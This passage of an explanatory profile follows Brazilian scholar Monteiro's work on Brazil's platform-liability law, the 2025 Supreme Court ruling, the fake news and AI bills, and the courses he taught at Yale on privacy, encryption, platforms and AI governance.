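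Meanwhile, Congress was debating Bill 2630 of 2020, known in Brazil as the fake news bill. Its 2021 version relied mostly on due process, transparency and self-regulation, much as InternetLab had recommended. The April 2023 version would have made platforms liable for harm from advertisements, and for breaching a duty of care during a 30-day "crisis protocol". It allowed fines of 50 million reais per infringement but named no enforcement agency, so the president could have chosen one.

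Google argued against the bill in a blog post linked from its Brazilian home page, and Telegram messaged its users that the bill would bring censorship. Moraes ordered both companies to remove their statements and made Telegram send users a text he had prepared. The bill had not passed by the end of 2023, and platform legislation remained stalled when the electoral court issued new content rules for the October 2024 local elections, according to Freedom House's *Brazil*.

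In the addendum, Monteiro discusses Moraes's order of August 30, 2024, blocking X throughout Brazil. X had refused to take down accounts and had not appointed a Brazilian representative. The order imposed fines on anyone who used the platform despite the block, although court decisions normally bind only the parties. Monteiro was more concerned about the order's use of general rules for foreign companies to require a representative. Taken literally, this reasoning would require every internet service available in Brazil to appoint one, and long-running disputes about how far the Marco Civil applies abroad would become irrelevant.

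### The case for stricter liability, and what the Supreme Court decided

While a person harmed by a post waits for a court order, the platform may earn advertising money from the attention the post gets. The platform is also much better placed than she is to notice that hundreds of accounts are posting the same threat. Clara Keller, a Brazilian scholar whom Monteiro cites, objects that the Marco Civil's focus on liability leaves most disputes over online content without scrutiny. A federal prosecutor who began investigating six platforms in 2021 reasoned that the safe harbor should not cover a company's failure to take safety measures, because that failure is the company's own wrong and not its users'.

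This case is strongest for paid advertisements. A platform that accepts money to promote a fraudulent investment has dealt with the advertiser and can check the ad before it runs. Monteiro worries that platforms will delete anything doubtful, but losing some ads does little harm to public debate. His concern is much more serious for the patient's video about the clinic, because the platform cannot tell who is right.

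The Supreme Court drew a similar line in the wording it adopted in June 2025. For most crimes and unlawful acts, a platform became liable if it ignored a notice. For paid ads and networks of bots, the court presumed liability even without a notice, unless the platform showed it had acted diligently and promptly. For a list of very serious content, including terrorism and child sexual abuse, a platform became liable for systemic failures, but not for a single missed post. The court still required a court order before a platform could be liable for defamation and similar offenses against honor, or for content in email and private messaging. The clinic would still have needed a judge's order to make the platform liable for the patient's video.

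The justices narrowed article 19 but did not strike it down entirely, the milder of the two outcomes that Monteiro had described as widely expected. "Last breaths" was therefore too gloomy a title for the rule on defamation, but a fair one for the safe harbor as Congress designed it. Monteiro had also seen that the pending case put pressure on Congress to legislate first. Congress did not pass the fake news bill in time, and the court wrote the rules itself.

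The 2025 wording also required internet companies operating in Brazil to keep a representative there, the general obligation that Monteiro had noticed in the X order a year earlier. The court made part of his own program binding too, by requiring platforms to adopt rules guaranteeing a notice system, due process and annual transparency reports. But it added these duties to stricter liability, whereas in 2021 he and his colleagues had proposed procedural duties as a way to avoid imprecise decisions about which content must be removed. Platforms now have more reason to remove content, though they must explain their removals better. The court did not create an independent regulator to oversee the new rules, and it left further legislation to Congress.

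## What has he done at Yale, and what has he said about AI?

Monteiro was at Yale by December 2022 and still teaching there in spring 2025. His known work on AI from those years consists of courses and two panel discussions. Searches found no papers, talks, interviews or posts from 2024 to 2026 in which he argues a position on AI.

### His posts

His first known affiliation at Yale was with the Information Society Project, a Yale Law School center for research on law, technology and society. Georgetown Law's *AI Governance Series*, a set of panel discussions the project co-hosted through 2024, lists "Art Pericles" of the Information Society Project as a speaker on December 2, 2022. This is almost certainly Monteiro, since the short name and affiliation both fit. The date also fits, because he probably left his post at InternetLab that year.

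The Knight First Amendment Institute biography, written before spring 2024, calls him a resident fellow of the project. Such fellows usually spend a limited period at a center doing their own research. By then he was also a lecturer at the Yale Jackson School of Global Affairs and the Schmidt Visiting Scholar in a program there on "Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power". Yale Daily News (2022) reported that the Jackson Institute for Global Affairs would become a school that fall.

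The Schmidt Program is part of the school's work on international security, alongside diplomatic history and grand strategy. Ted Wittenstein, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat, oversees the program. In *Global Challenges, Global Solutions*, an undated interview in The Politic, he says he wants policy students to become technically fluent and technical students to see why their research matters to global affairs. His main worries about AI are automated disinformation, autonomous weapons and hostile states that find weaknesses in American systems.

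Monteiro was an unusual choice for a program with those concerns. He had also written about disinformation, but mostly about how court and government efforts to suppress it affect speech.

The latest dated evidence of his position is the syllabus for a spring 2025 computer science course, which places him at both the Jackson School and Yale Law School. The course ended with an exam on April 24. Visiting posts and fellowships are usually temporary, and no later source found shows whether he still holds his.

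Monteiro kept writing about platforms after he moved to Yale. He sent his comment on the January 8 attack to Meta's Oversight Board in March 2023, after joining the Information Society Project, and his Cambridge chapter on the Marco Civil came later. The conferences in his biography also suggest a focus on speech and privacy more than AI. They include the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, the Platform Governance Network Conference and a Knight Institute symposium on free speech and misinformation.

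### The two panels, and Brazil's AI bill

The December 2022 panel discussed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles that the White House had published two months earlier. Monteiro appeared with Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Blueprint. Georgetown published the list of speakers but no summary.

On February 3, 2023, he joined a panel on Brazil's draft AI bill. Justice Ricardo Cueva of the Superior Court of Justice and Laura Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, presented the draft. Georgetown Law summarized their remarks and the general discussion but attributed nothing to Monteiro.

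The draft set out principles, rights, risk categories, governance measures and enforcement. Cueva and Mendes explained that general principles alone had not been enough, so the drafters wanted comprehensive, enforceable rules. A person affected by an AI system could enforce her rights in court herself, and a possible future agency would enforce the general rules. The rights would apply whenever a system affected someone, while the government's measures would become stricter as the effect on people grew.

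If a company used software to reject job applicants, an applicant could invoke her rights without first showing that the software belonged to a high-risk category. The category would affect what the company had to do before and while using the software. The panel found liability harder, because one firm may supply a general tool that another uses for hiring, and it is not obvious which should pay if the tool discriminates.

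A committee of jurists had written the base text in 2022, and Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it as Bill 2338 in May 2023, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee was to consider it. It was still there in late May 2026, when Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected it to return to the agenda together with a bill from the executive that would create a national system for regulating and governing AI.

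The warning about government capture in Monteiro's 2021 InternetLab report could also apply to an AI regulator, though he doesn't seem to have said so publicly.

He comes closest to a published argument about AI in that 2021 InternetLab report, which covers the software platforms use to moderate posts. Its proposal for notices and appeals is based on the assumption that automated moderation will continue and will make mistakes. It contains little about AI in hiring, lending or policing, where the decision may not concern speech and the company may never have dealt with the person affected.

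### Teaching law to programmers

Monteiro was due to teach "The Global Law and Policy of Artificial Intelligence" in spring 2024. Yale offered it to law students and to graduate students of global affairs. No syllabus turned up, so it isn't clear which countries' laws he chose or how he compared them.

Much more is known about CPSC 310, an undergraduate computer science course on the political problems that computing creates. *CPSC 310* (Feigenbaum and Lima Monteiro, 2025) lists 24 planned lectures. Monteiro and Joan Feigenbaum, a Yale computer scientist who works on cryptography and security, were each to give nine alone. They were to share another four, and guests were to give the other two. The schedule was subject to revision.

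In earlier years, Yale also offered a version of the course cross-listed in political science, and students in both versions attended the same lectures. Yale dropped that version in 2025, so every student needed some background in programming, and the four homework assignments could include both code and short essays.

After some technical background, the course covers privacy, then platforms, then AI governance, with three solo lectures by Monteiro on each. The order makes sense because many disputes about AI began as disputes about personal data or the software that ranks and removes posts.

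The reading for his second privacy lecture is a 2014 chapter by Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum on how big data gets around anonymity and consent. They argue that a company can recognize and influence someone without learning her name, and can infer facts about her from what other people have disclosed. If enough customers reveal both their shopping habits and a pregnancy, a retailer can guess that another customer with the same habits is pregnant, though she never agreed to tell anyone. This is awkward for a defender of anonymity like Monteiro, whose dissertation was mainly concerned with whether the state could force speakers to give their names. A right to withhold a name does not help much against this kind of inference.

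The two teachers assigned readings from opposite sides of the encryption debate. Feigenbaum's included *Apple is selling you a phone, not civil liberties*, in which Susan Hennessey and Benjamin Wittes criticized Apple for refusing to help the FBI unlock a phone. For class two days later, Monteiro, whose doctoral thesis was on encryption, assigned two papers by Hal Abelson and other security experts. In one, they argue that giving governments guaranteed access to encrypted data would make everyone less secure. In the other, they make a similar case against client-side scanning, in which software checks the files on a person's phone before they are encrypted.

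For the next session, which they taught jointly on February 11, they assigned a *Washington Post* report from February 7 that Britain had ordered Apple to let it spy on users' encrypted accounts. They also assigned Alan Rozenshtein's article on "surveillance intermediaries", the technology companies that hold people's data and can resist or slow government requests for it.

Monteiro's reading list shows what he thinks students should weigh, not what he believes. For his opening lecture on privacy, for example, he assigned a chapter by Neil Richards, whose defense of privacy he had criticized in his dissertation for depending too much on surveillance's bad effects.

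The platform lectures start with familiar questions about who makes the rules for online speech, then turn to recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. In the last one, Monteiro discusses proposals that go further than his own. Francis Fukuyama wants independent companies to supply the filters through which people view a platform. Mike Masnick would replace platforms with open protocols, shared technical standards on which anyone can build a service, as with email. The InternetLab report aimed to make a powerful company treat its users fairly. Fukuyama and Masnick would rather reduce the company's power, but a user who picks her own filter would still have no way to appeal if other people's filters hid her posts.

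### The lectures on AI governance

Monteiro begins with what AI is and what it means to govern it. *AI and Global Governance* (2023), by Michael Veale, Kira Matus and Robert Gorwa, surveys the ways people have tried to govern AI, including ethics councils, technical standards, contracts, international agreements and national laws that affect companies abroad. It encourages readers to ask who benefits from each.

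He pairs it with a 2019 essay by the American law professor Frank Pasquale, who distinguishes two waves of work on algorithmic accountability. Researchers in the first wave try to improve existing systems, while those in the second ask whether anyone should use the systems at all and who should control them. When facial recognition fails more often on darker skin, for example, a first-wave critic asks for better training data, but a second-wave critic points out that a more accurate system may let the police track more people. Monteiro had similarly argued in 2017 that blanket surveillance would be wrong even if it worked exactly as intended.

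His next AI lecture, on April 3, covers transparency and interpretability. If a bank uses a neural network to assess loans, it could publish the network's code and every number inside it, and still nobody might be able to say why the network turned down a particular customer. Interpretability researchers try to make such decisions understandable. Monteiro assigned an introduction to the subject by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner.

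The other reading is *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), in which Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenge the assumption that people who can see inside a system can understand it and hold it to account. They list ten limits of transparency. For example, disclosure achieves little if those who receive it have no power to act on it, and an organization can bury important facts under trivial ones. A system may change so often that an accurate description soon goes out of date, and sometimes its own engineers cannot explain what it does. Ananny and Crawford conclude that looking inside the code is not enough, because an algorithm's effects depend on the people and institutions around it.

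This is a serious challenge to anyone who relies on transparency, as Monteiro did in his work on platforms. The 2021 proposal partly answers it, because a user with a right of appeal can act on what she learns. The reporting duties are more vulnerable to the challenge. If a platform publishes how many Brazilian posts it removed, someone still needs the skill to interpret the figures and the authority to make the company change. The InternetLab report left the question of enforcement largely open.

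But disclosure can be useful, and Ananny and Crawford do not show otherwise. Monteiro's comment on Meta is a good example, because outsiders could not begin to judge whether the company had acted well without knowing what its policy in Brazil had been.

Monteiro's last solo lecture, on April 10, covers ethics, trust and risk management. In *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2023), Luke Munn argues that the many ethical codes for AI have failed to prevent harm. He says that words such as "fairness" are too vague or contested to apply, that the codes have little influence in an industry and an education system that mostly ignore ethics, and that companies face no penalty for breaking them. He also calls the codes a dangerous diversion because they use up money and effort that could go into work such as auditing systems.

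Susumu Hirano, who helped write Japan's AI guidelines, defended the opposite view at a Georgetown panel in April 2022. He thought that companies are willing to follow rules they have helped to write, and that binding law might do more harm than good. Munn's argument is stronger when following a principle would mean giving up a profitable product, since only goodwill then holds the company to its promise. His claim about diversion is weaker, because he would need to show that the effort would otherwise have gone into something more useful, and some principles have led to law. The drafters of Brazil's bill drew on the White House's nonbinding blueprint, then added rights and enforcement because they thought principles were not enough.

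For risk management, Monteiro assigned a video on the European Union's AI Act and a podcast on regulating AI risks with Margot Kaminski, an American law professor. The Act sets stricter requirements for AI used for something like recruitment than for AI that poses little risk. At another Georgetown event in June 2024, Przemysław Pałka, a Polish law professor, objected that this leaves companies to decide which risks are acceptable and how to reduce them, which he considered a threat to civil liberties.

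Managing risk has an advantage over lawsuits because it can make a company test its hiring software before anyone loses a job to it. But a company can do all the required tests and still wrong an applicant, who then needs a right of her own. That is the reason to combine risk management with individual rights, as the Brazilian drafters tried to do.
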